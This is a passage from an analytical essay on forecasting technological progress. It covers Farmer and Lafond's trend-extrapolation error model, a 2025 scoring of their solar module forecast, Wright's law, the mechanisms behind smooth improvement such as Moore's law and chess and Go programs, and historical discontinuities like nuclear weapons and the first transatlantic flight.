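If shocks are permanent, they accumulate, and the forecast gets less certain with every year. The error after τ years is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the τ future shocks.

The yearly shocks partly cancel, because some years are better than expected and others worse. If each shock has a variance of K², their sum over τ years has a variance of τK², so its typical size grows with the square root of time and only doubles between the first year and the fourth. An error in the estimated drift has the same sign every year, so its effect grows in proportion to time. With m years of data, the estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, which adds τ²K²/m to the variance of the forecast error after τ years. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from the drift estimate.

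The volatility is also an estimate, and in a short record it can be much too low by luck. Allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond calculate the expected squared error, in units of the estimated volatility squared, as

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first factor is 2 when there are five past changes and 1.07 when there are 33. The formula needs at least four changes, because with three or fewer the expected squared error is not finite. The table shows the square root of the result, which is the typical error as a multiple of the estimated volatility.

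| Past yearly changes | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, partly because many records give yearly averages, which blur a sudden change across two years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each new shock recur in the following year:

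y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1).

Shocks that come in runs cancel less, so the errors are larger. In the error formula, the term τ + τ²/m becomes A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m).

With their preferred θ of 0.63, a long-range forecast from a long record has a typical error almost 40 per cent larger than if shocks were independent. For the device that now costs 60 dollars, the 95 per cent prediction interval widens from about 25–52 dollars to about 23–57 dollars.

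### The test on 53 technologies

Most of the data came from a collection that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gathered from published studies. It covers chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each year in each record, they estimated the drift and volatility from only the previous five changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data. This gave 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead.

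The 6,391 hindcasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because hindcasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Long records also supply many more hindcasts than short ones. The 79-year record for American milk supplies 1,270, about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight. To allow for the overlap, they simulated many artificial collections with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, ran the same hindcasts on them, and compared the errors with those from the real data.

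The real errors grew with the forecasting period much as the formula predicts. But when the shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were about half the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the two agree for periods from one to 20 years, although the fit was poorest at one and two years.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, which makes this agreement less impressive. When they estimated θ directly from the yearly changes, they got an average of about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. The higher value may be compensating for something else that the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time. Still, a single value had to fit 20 different forecasting periods, and quite possibly none would have. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell from such short records whether their model is correctly specified.

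Varying the length of the record gives better evidence that the trends were steady. When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used in each forecast from four to 16, the errors shrank by roughly the amount the formula predicts. If technologies had often switched to new trends, adding older data would have made the forecasts less accurate.

Over long periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For longer forecasts, there is some evidence of a real bias, but it comes from fewer technologies. A planner looking 15 or 20 years ahead therefore has some reason to expect costs slightly above the median forecast.

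Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. A straight line fits the relationship well:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (−μ).

The cost of geothermal electricity fell by about 5 per cent a year with a volatility of 0.02, so in a typical year it was within about 2 per cent of the expected value. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, so a typical shock could more than double or halve the expected cost in a year. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect faster-improving technologies to be more volatile. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

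### The solar forecast, scored in 2025

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For 2025, 12 years later, these numbers give a median forecast of

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12) ≈ $0.25 per watt

in 2013 dollars. The basic error term is 12 + 144/33, or about 16.4, and the correction for autocorrelation raises it to 29.8. Multiplying by 0.15² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the logarithm. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about a fifth of the median to five times the median, or roughly $0.05 to $1.25. It includes the 2013 price, and the forecast gives a probability of about 7 per cent that modules would be no cheaper in 2025 than in 2013.

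Module prices in 2025 depended on where the buyer was. Chinese export prices averaged $0.085 per watt in May, according to pv magazine (2025), a trade publication. Modules delivered in Europe cost about $0.102 in late February, according to pv magazine's *Global solar module prices largely stabilize with upward momentum* (2025). Modules delivered in the United States cost $0.263 in May, according to pv magazine's *China module prices steady amid bearish outlook* (2025). The table converts these quotes to 2013 dollars, assuming that US prices in general had risen by about 35 per cent.

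| Market | Price per watt in 2025 | In 2013 dollars | Forecast probability of a price this low or lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese exports | $0.085 | $0.063 | 5% |
| Europe | $0.102 | $0.076 | 7% |
| United States | $0.263 | $0.195 | 39% |

All three prices are within the 95 per cent interval, but the median forecast was three to four times too high for Europe and China. Prices there had fallen by 18 or 19 per cent a year instead of about 10, and had reached a level that the median forecast predicted for the late 2030s. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the interval's lower bound would have been about $0.075, and the Chinese price would have been below it.

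The US price is closest to the median but the worst for judging the forecast, because import duties raise it. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, put the average US price in the third quarter of 2024 at 190 per cent above the global spot price. The European price is a better choice, and Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses a European benchmark to continue Farmer and Lafond's series after 2009.

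The forecast could miss by this much without any single extraordinary year. NREL reports that global spot prices fell by 22 per cent in 2024, only about one standard deviation faster than the drift. Several years like that, with few slower ones to offset them, are enough to produce the gap.

Some of the fall may also reflect lower profits rather than cheaper production. *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*, a statement by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), describes a rapid expansion of clean-energy manufacturing, especially in China, that left manufacturers with thin margins and prices close to production cost. Manufacturers cannot cut their margins indefinitely. IRENA expects renewable energy costs to keep falling until 2035, but far more slowly than before.

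The forecast's measured accuracy also depends on which data series is used. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for 2023 of $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, fairly close to the median forecast of $0.30, but NREL's figures imply a spot price below $0.12 by the end of 2023. Both values fall within the forecast interval, but we can't tell from one forecast whether such intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

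### Wright's law

Wright's law is the rule that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total amount ever made. It goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, turned it into a forecasting method like the one above:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + noise,

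where x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω measures how strongly cost responds to it. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For solar modules, they estimated ω at −0.38, so each doubling makes modules about 23 per cent cheaper.

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a steady rate. Cumulative production of solar modules grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, so it doubled about every 2.2 years. Multiplying this rate by −0.38 gives a cost drift of −0.121. Lafond and colleagues measured the same drift directly, from a somewhat longer record than the one in the 2013 forecast.

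They tested Wright's law on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out two whose production data were missing or unsuitable. Their hindcasts used the true later values of cumulative production, which a real forecaster would not have known. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the generalised Moore's law, mainly over the longest periods, for which there were few hindcasts.

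Their error formula helps explain the small difference. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the expected squared error with independent shocks is

σ² × [τ + (sum of future changes in x)² / (sum of squared past changes in x)].

When x changes by the same amount every year, the expression in square brackets becomes τ + τ²/m, as before. Wright's law can do much better only if the growth of cumulative production varied enough in the past to show how cost responds to it. That growth seldom varies so much, because one bad year barely changes the cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for this effect: if production grows by 10 per cent a year, cumulative production is only about 22 per cent as volatile as yearly production.

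Other researchers disagree about which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier test by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law much better. They also cite work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer think the question of which method is best is still open.

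The choice of rule matters most when production is about to speed up or slow down. A government that wants to know whether buying more solar panels will make them cheaper cannot learn this from a rule that depends only on the date. It can use Wright's law, but only if production causes the fall in cost. Production and cost could also be correlated because cheaper products sell better.

Baumgärtner and Farmer show that extending the cost trend over time and applying Wright's law give different forecasts when growth slows. If solar and wind power kept expanding at recent rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extending the trend over time gives a median cost for solar electricity of about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives 12 to 15 dollars under plausible scenarios with slower growth. The difference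 is large in percentage terms, but Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

Someone using Wright's law must also forecast production, which can introduce large errors. Wagenvoort (2026) notes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. For a new technology, it can even be unclear what to count as cumulative production. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examined electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Forecasters must decide whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for the others, and in this study plausible answers led to widely different cost forecasts.

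### Later evidence, and a trend made of two parts

Baumgärtner and Farmer report that Farmer and Lafond's method has so far forecast renewable costs well, with outcomes typically inside the 95 per cent intervals. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and climate, had previously overestimated these costs substantially. This supports using extrapolation over these widely used models. It is weaker evidence that the median forecasts are accurate, because the intervals are wide enough to contain the outcome even when the median is wrong by a factor of three, as it was for European solar prices in 2025.

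Baumgärtner and Farmer did not retest the worldwide forecasts, because two short series would have told them little. Much of the supporting evidence also comes from the same circle of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this work at one Oxford institute.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's contribution is to forecast the parts of a cost separately. For solar farms, the cost of the modules and the cost of everything else, such as wiring, installation and permits, have each fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. For wind farms, the turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, while the other construction costs have shown no long-term decline. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from experience.

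If one part of a cost falls and the rest stays constant, the total cannot keep falling by the same percentage each year. Suppose a wind farm costs 100 units, 60 for turbines and 40 for everything else. If turbines get 4 per cent cheaper each year and the other costs stay constant, the total falls by 2.4 per cent in the first year. Extending that rate for 50 years predicts a cost of about 30 units, but the two parts would add up to about 48. By the same reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near 35. Constant costs hidden in a total could also contribute to the slower progress that Farmer and Lafond found over long periods.

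### Objections to the test

The most serious objection to the test is that Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged improvement from each technology's complete record, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have seen. They were therefore more likely to exclude a technology that improved for six years and then stopped, which is the kind forecasters get wrong.

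Farmer and Lafond reply that they set out to study technologies that improve, and that their results barely change when they remove data. In one check, they discarded about half of the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the errors grew in the same way. But every sample came from the 53 technologies they had already selected, so the check cannot reveal a bias in the selection. Lafond and colleagues also warn that the records in the original collection come from published studies of falling costs and do not represent technologies in general. The results therefore apply better to a technology with a long record of improvement than to one that has only begun to improve.

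Another objection is that the model does not allow for a break in the trend. Breaks in the cost records added to the measured errors, which widens the intervals on average. But the interval for a technology that is about to break from its trend is no wider than that for a steady technology with the same past volatility.

The extra width also allows only for breaks as large as those in these records. Farmer and Lafond assume normally distributed shocks and found little evidence of more extreme ones. Suppose someone in 1935 had applied their method to the strength of explosives, assuming a generous volatility of 5 per cent a year. The first nuclear weapons would have been about 30 standard deviations above the median forecast for 1945, which is practically impossible under the model.

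Farmer and Lafond tested unit cost rather than performance because they had cost data and could compare it across technologies. Even cost is an imperfect measure, since a television may stay at the same price while its picture improves. They expect that adjusting costs better for quality would make the forecasts more accurate, but nobody has assembled such data for the whole collection. Measures of performance may also have limits that an exponential trend would eventually pass. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, includes S-shaped curves, which flatten as they approach a maximum.

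None of the OCR series described earlier has the four yearly changes that the error formula requires, but a rough calculation for Tesseract can borrow the relationship between drift and volatility from the cost data. Errors in the early Las Vegas tests fell by 27.5 per cent in a year, which corresponds to a drift of −0.32 and a volatility of about 0.26. For a forecast 18 years ahead from a single yearly change, the error term is 18 + 18²/1, or 342, almost all of it from uncertainty about the drift. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 130 in either direction. The forecast of 46 errors on the magazine pages was too low by a factor of about 310, which is only 1.2 standard deviations. A forecaster who calculated this interval would have seen that one year of progress was almost useless for predicting the error rate in 2013.

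## Why some technologies improve smoothly

Farmer and Lafond measured how steady cost trends have been, but their model does not explain the steadiness. Four explanations are common: many small improvements may average out, new methods may take over before old ones are exhausted, the resources devoted to a technology may grow steadily, or firms may plan their work around the trend. A forecaster needs to know which applies, because each breaks down in different circumstances.

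### Averaging over many parts

Suppose a product has n equally expensive parts, and over the next year the cost of each part either falls by 20 per cent or stays the same, with equal probability. The expected fall in the total cost is 10 per cent, however many parts there are. With one part, the total falls by either 0 or 20 per cent, so the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. With n independent parts, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation is 10/√n percentage points.

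| Number of parts | Standard deviation, in percentage points | As a share of the average fall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 25 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% |

Averaging across many parts makes a technology improve smoothly only if the parts are similar in cost and improve independently. If one part makes up half the cost and 50 others share the rest, the standard deviation is about 5 points, about the same as with four equal parts. Shared causes, such as the price of electricity, also limit the averaging. If the correlation between parts is 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below about 3 points, however many parts there are.

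The cost records suggest that averaging is often far from complete. Geothermal electricity costs fluctuated little from year to year, which fits the explanation well. But the volatility of solar module prices was larger than their average yearly improvement, although their long-run fall was still regular enough to forecast roughly.

### When parts must change together

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models products whose parts depend on each other. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, may also change the cost of packing and storage. In the simplest version of the model, each part affects d parts, including itself. Each attempt at innovation picks a part at random and draws new random costs for the d parts it affects. The new costs replace the old ones only if their sum is lower.

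Improvements get harder to find as a product gets cheaper. If a single part's possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its current cost is c, a random new version is cheaper with probability c. Half of all attempts succeed at a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred succeeds at 0.01. A cheaper version halves the cost on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. When d parts must change together, the chance of success shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to c^d.

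After many attempts, the cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−α), with α = 1/(γd*).

γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, and d* is the design complexity, which equals d when every part affects the same number of others. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd*) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when γd* is 1 and eight times as many when it is 3. When it is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, a common figure in industrial records. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate.

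In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part can get cheaper through an attempt that starts with it or with any other part that affects it. The easiest route is the one that changes the fewest parts at once. The design complexity d* is the size of this smallest group for whichever part has the hardest "easiest route":

d* = max over parts i of (min over parts j that affect i of d_j).

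McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts to see how bottlenecks, the parts hardest to improve, affect how smoothly a technology progresses. In one design, four parts were equally hard to improve, each with a difficulty of 2. Their costs stayed similar, the random variations in their improvement averaged out, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another design, one part had a difficulty of 4 and the next hardest only 2. The hardest part came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and occasionally dropped sharply.

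Smooth progress can therefore end without any outside shock. As the other parts get cheaper, the slowest-improving part makes up more of the total cost, so averaging across parts smooths the trend less. The wind farms described earlier show a similar shift, since turbines get cheaper while other construction costs do not.

McNerney and colleagues did not test whether design complexity predicts actual rates of improvement. They proposed comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with the cost histories of the same technologies, but γ is hard to measure separately, and so is the number of attempts. The innovators in their model also search at random within a fixed design and learn nothing from earlier attempts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.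 The model shows how one process can produce both steady and jumpy progress, but it does not show that real technologies work this way.

### One method after another

A single method often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a plateau. A series of such curves can still add up to a smooth trend if each new method starts producing gains before the old one levels off.

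Suppose each new method eventually makes a technology ten times better, with the gain following a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale and most of it coming within about nine years. If a new method arrives every ten years, the rate of improvement varies between about 18 and 35 per cent a year. With ordinary measurement noise, this would look much like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If a new method arrives only every twenty years, improvement slows to less than 2 per cent a year between methods, and the chart looks like a staircase.

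Computer chips provide some evidence for this mechanism. The number of components on a chip rose about 65,000-fold between 1960 and 1975. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that Moore attributed a factor of 32 to smaller components, a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 100 to cleverer design. He thought the gains from clever design were almost exhausted and could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the 1970s.

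Moore's forecast was too pessimistic. He was right that one source of progress was running out, but he underestimated what would replace it. Memory chips went on quadrupling in capacity every three years, or doubling every 18 months. For about a decade, manufacturers mostly shrank the basic memory design of the mid-1970s. In the late 1980s they began to build memory cells in three dimensions, which fit more of them into the same area.

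A trend can continue past the physical limit of one method if another method replaces it, but it will stop if a limit applies to every available method. Smooth improvement in the past does not guarantee that a replacement will be ready in time. OCR also went through a succession of methods, yet Tesseract's accuracy on the 1995 pages barely changed for 18 years.

### Steadily growing inputs

Under McNerney's formula, cost falls by a steady percentage each year only if the total number of attempts grows exponentially. If α is 1/3 and the total grows by 10 per cent a year, cost falls by about 3 per cent a year indefinitely. If people instead make the same number of attempts every year, the annual fall shrinks from about 3 per cent in the eleventh year to 0.7 per cent in the fifty-first.

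A shortage of engineers can stop a technology from improving smoothly. According to *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), designing a chip with twice as many transistors used to take twice as many engineers. From the 1980s, software automated much of the design work and removed this constraint. Without this software, Moore's law would have stalled in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per chip.

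Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the contributions of better algorithms and faster computers to software progress in game playing, factoring large numbers, logic problems, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

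Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a rating scale on which a player 100 points stronger than an opponent should score about 64 per cent. A rule of thumb among chess programmers was that doubling processor speed added 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year, which is consistent with Grace's rough estimate that hardware contributed half. This also helps explain why ratings rose steadily, because if each doubling adds the same number of points, exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in rating.

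Go programs improved by an average of about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is one extra move that the weaker player gets at the start. Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches against strong teenage players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but it also stayed the same for three years. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. More programmers also worked on Go full time from about 1990, increasingly in teams, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

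Growing inputs are even more obvious in factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The record for the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time spent on each record rose about ten-thousand-fold. The growing input can also be data. In two studies of speech recognition that Grace cites, each doubling of the training data reduced the word error rate by about the same number of percentage points.

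The overall estimate of 50 to 100 per cent is rough, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence". In competitions, programs for logic problems became 5 to 15 per cent faster a year, but the gains varied widely between problems. Between 1970 and 1995, better algorithms made some simulations of magnetic materials ten million times faster, while better hardware made them a thousand times faster. Grace warns that people often choose such examples because progress was fast.

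### Chess and Go since the survey

Progress in computer chess had already become less regular before Grace's survey appeared. Almost all the improvement between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a long-running rating list, moved to faster hardware at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures the jump on that list as four years of progress and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

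Chess programs then changed method, with engines based on deep learning rising in the late 2010s (Bilalić, *Computers and chess masters*, 2024). In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played 100 games against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72 (*Truth from zero*, 2017). Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the old rate. One match is a rough measure, but it suggests that even a radical change of method can leave the long-run trend almost unchanged.

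Computer Go improved much more abruptly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage attributes much of the improvement to a sudden increase in inputs. Individuals, pairs or university groups developed most earlier Go programs, while 15 to 20 people developed AlphaGo. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, whereas Brundage found no competitor with more than about 36 ordinary processors. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs.

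The size of the jump in Go was more surprising than its date. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make the forecast two years early.

Better algorithms and the computing used for training, rather than the hardware used during play, must explain most of AlphaGo's later improvement. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give approximate ratings of 3,100 for the version that beat Fan Hui and over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. At 100 points per doubling of computing power, a gain of 1,900 points would have required about 19 doublings. But the earlier version played on 176 graphics processors, while AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's specialised AI chips and used far less power.

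Forecasts based on steady inputs are therefore reliable only while those inputs stay steady. Tesseract's progress stopped when Hewlett-Packard withdrew its developers, and Go programs improved suddenly when a large company took an interest. Grace's survey found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning, but by 2017 AI Impacts was reporting that the field had sped up.

### Firms that aim at the trend

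Firms can help make a forecast come true by planning around it. Flamm argues that no law of physics made Moore's law inevitable. Chip makers expected their competitors to introduce new products on its schedule, so they had to keep up, even if a slower pace would have been more profitable for everyone. According to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore himself later said the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

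In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned this informal expectation into a published plan, or roadmap. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes how groups of experts listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve over the next 15 years. They marked a target white if a manufacturable solution existed, yellow if one was known but not yet in use, and red if nobody knew how to meet it. Engineers called the red area the "redbrick wall". Researchers could see from it which problems they had to solve, and by when, to keep the trend going.

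Planners could set such detailed targets because they understood how shrinking a transistor would change its behaviour. Reducing its length and width by 30% roughly halves its area (0.7² ≈ 0.49), so about twice as many fit on a chip. In 1974, Robert Dennard published a rule for reducing the voltage and current in proportion, so that the denser chip produced no more heat per unit of area.

The targets for memory cells proved fairly accurate. In 2001 the roadmap gave a cell size of 0.135 square micrometres and a target of 0.0019 for 2016. The 2017 edition listed 0.00265 for that year, with a forecast of 0.00194 for 2019. The industry had therefore shrunk the cell roughly fifty-fold and was about three years behind the 2001 target. Successive editions repeatedly slowed or sped up the schedule.

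Firms sometimes moved faster than the roadmap, however. They introduced one generation of chips a year earlier than the 1994 edition had planned. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but firms brought out the next generation after two years. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the faster progress came from coordination and how much came from convincing suppliers that the pace was about to increase.

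Historians and commentators also disagree about how much of Moore's law was a human choice. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts Kevin Kelly, who thinks the trend is inherent in the materials, with David Brock, who compares it to legislation that the industry agreed to uphold. Shared targets could explain why the trend stayed so regular, but not how it began, because Moore based his 1965 chart on seven years of data from before the law existed. Some of the regularity also comes from redefining the law. Its doubling time changed from one year to two and then to 18 months, and Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as a sequence of related laws.

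A shared target stops working when firms can no longer meet it or afford to try. The cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached 14 billion dollars in 2015, so fewer and fewer companies could build the most advanced ones. The technical obstacles were also getting closer. In 2001, the redbrick wall for memory cells, the point beyond which there was no known manufacturing solution, was 12 years away, and engineers got past it in time with a radically different transistor structure. In 2017, the wall was only four years away. Cell sizes had kept shrinking at nearly the planned rate, so someone who tracked only them would have missed this warning.

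## How sudden jumps arise, and how often

Smooth progress comes from many contributions of similar size that enter the record one after another. A jump occurs when one contribution is far larger than the rest, or when years of gradual progress enter the record on a single day. Historical jumps vary widely in how much warning preceded them and who could have noticed it.

### New physical principles

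Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release it by splitting atomic nuclei. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that matter typically stores about 100,000 times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per kilogram. Even the least concentrated nuclear store holds about 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the most concentrated chemical one, with nothing in between. Chemists could gradually improve explosives, but no chemical compound could cross that gap, so any nuclear weapon that worked reasonably well was bound to far exceed the earlier trend.

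Grace lists other features of the bomb that may have contributed. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices to build it, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain itself. One case is not enough to determine how much each of these mattered, but the gap in energy was probably the most important, because a smaller budget would have delayed the bomb without making it much weaker.

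The physicists Frisch and Peierls could calculate the bomb's power in March 1940 because others had already measured what happens when a uranium nucleus splits. It releases about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times as much as a typical chemical reaction between two molecules, and emits more than two neutrons on average, which can split further nuclei. Frisch and Peierls described a possibility that had been overlooked in earlier discussions, which had seemed to rule out a bomb.

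*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* finds that Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but considers their analysis fundamentally sound. Their forecast also helped to bring about the jump it predicted. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* traces how the memorandum led to a British committee whose 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme.

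The discovery of ceramic superconductors surprised theorists as well. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen slowly since 1911, when mercury was found to superconduct below 4.2 kelvin. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller, who had been concentrating on oxides instead of the usual metal alloys since 1983, found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. AI Impacts measures this as 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend. In 1987 a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, set a record 140 years ahead of the trend, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

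The superconducting temperatures reported in 1986 gave little reason for excitement on their own. Someone who also knew that theory put the ceiling near 30 kelvin, and that nobody expected much from ceramics, had about a year's notice that the old trend might not hold. They still could not have calculated how far the new materials would go.

Most new science does not cause a jump of this kind. Grace counts roughly 70 scientific discoveries of similar standing in the twentieth century, and the study found large, clear jumps from only two of them, nuclear fission and the new superconductors. AI Impacts did not look for the effects of most of the rest, so others could have caused jumps too. But the eight trends in the study that were closest to basic physics, such as the energy of particle accelerators, were not especially prone to jumps.

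### A threshold on another dimension

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in a converted bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts measures this jump as equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aeroplanes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, which was about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and competing for the record required flying about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, in 1919, their speed had been improving for sixteen years.

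A simple calculation shows how waiting for one threshold creates a jump in another metric. Suppose the old technology gains *a* knots a year and the new one gains *b*. The new one draws level in speed but has to wait *w* years before it has the range to compete. Its lead on the day it enters, measured in years of the old technology's progress, is

jump = w × (b − a) / a.

Aeroplanes gained about 5 knots a year between 1903 and 1919, and AI Impacts' figure implies that ships gained about a quarter of a knot a year. At those rates, each year of waiting adds 19 years to the jump, so a 16-year wait produces a jump of 304 years, close to the measured 351. The calculation overstates the Wright brothers' speed relative to ships, because it compares their top speed with a liner's average over a whole crossing. Measured the same way, their aeroplane was probably slower than the ships, and aeroplanes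 caught up somewhat later.

Anyone who kept records of how far and how fast aeroplanes flew could have predicted the jump. The year was harder to predict, partly because the First World War suspended the *Daily Mail*'s large prize for flying across the Atlantic. Many competitors prepared to fly as soon as peace returned.

Telegraph cables have an even sharper threshold, because a cable that spans nine-tenths of an ocean carries no messages. Telegraphs already worked on land before the first transatlantic cable opened in 1858, but a message from New York to London still took more than a week by ship. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. However, the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the jump disappears if progress is measured with messages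 that long.

The first cable failed after about a month, and the next working one, in 1866, scored 1,335 years. People had plenty of warning of these jumps. The businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts over nine years and repeatedly raised money for them from the public. Anybody who had heard of the project knew roughly how much a working cable would improve on the record, but not when, or whether, one would work.

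### A faster trend overtakes a slower one

When a fast-improving technology overtakes a slow one and nothing keeps it out of the record, *w* in the formula is zero and there is no jump. The record starts to climb at the faster rate. Ballistic missiles produced a jump because rockets had become faster than aeroplanes long before they could cross an ocean.

A short calculation gives the speed that a crossing requires. A projectile launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, travels a distance R = v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, which gives

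ground speed = √(gR/2).

For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this comes to 3,570 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. The first missile to cross therefore had to be at least twenty times faster than the fastest aeroplane on the route in 1945, however gradually rockets had developed.

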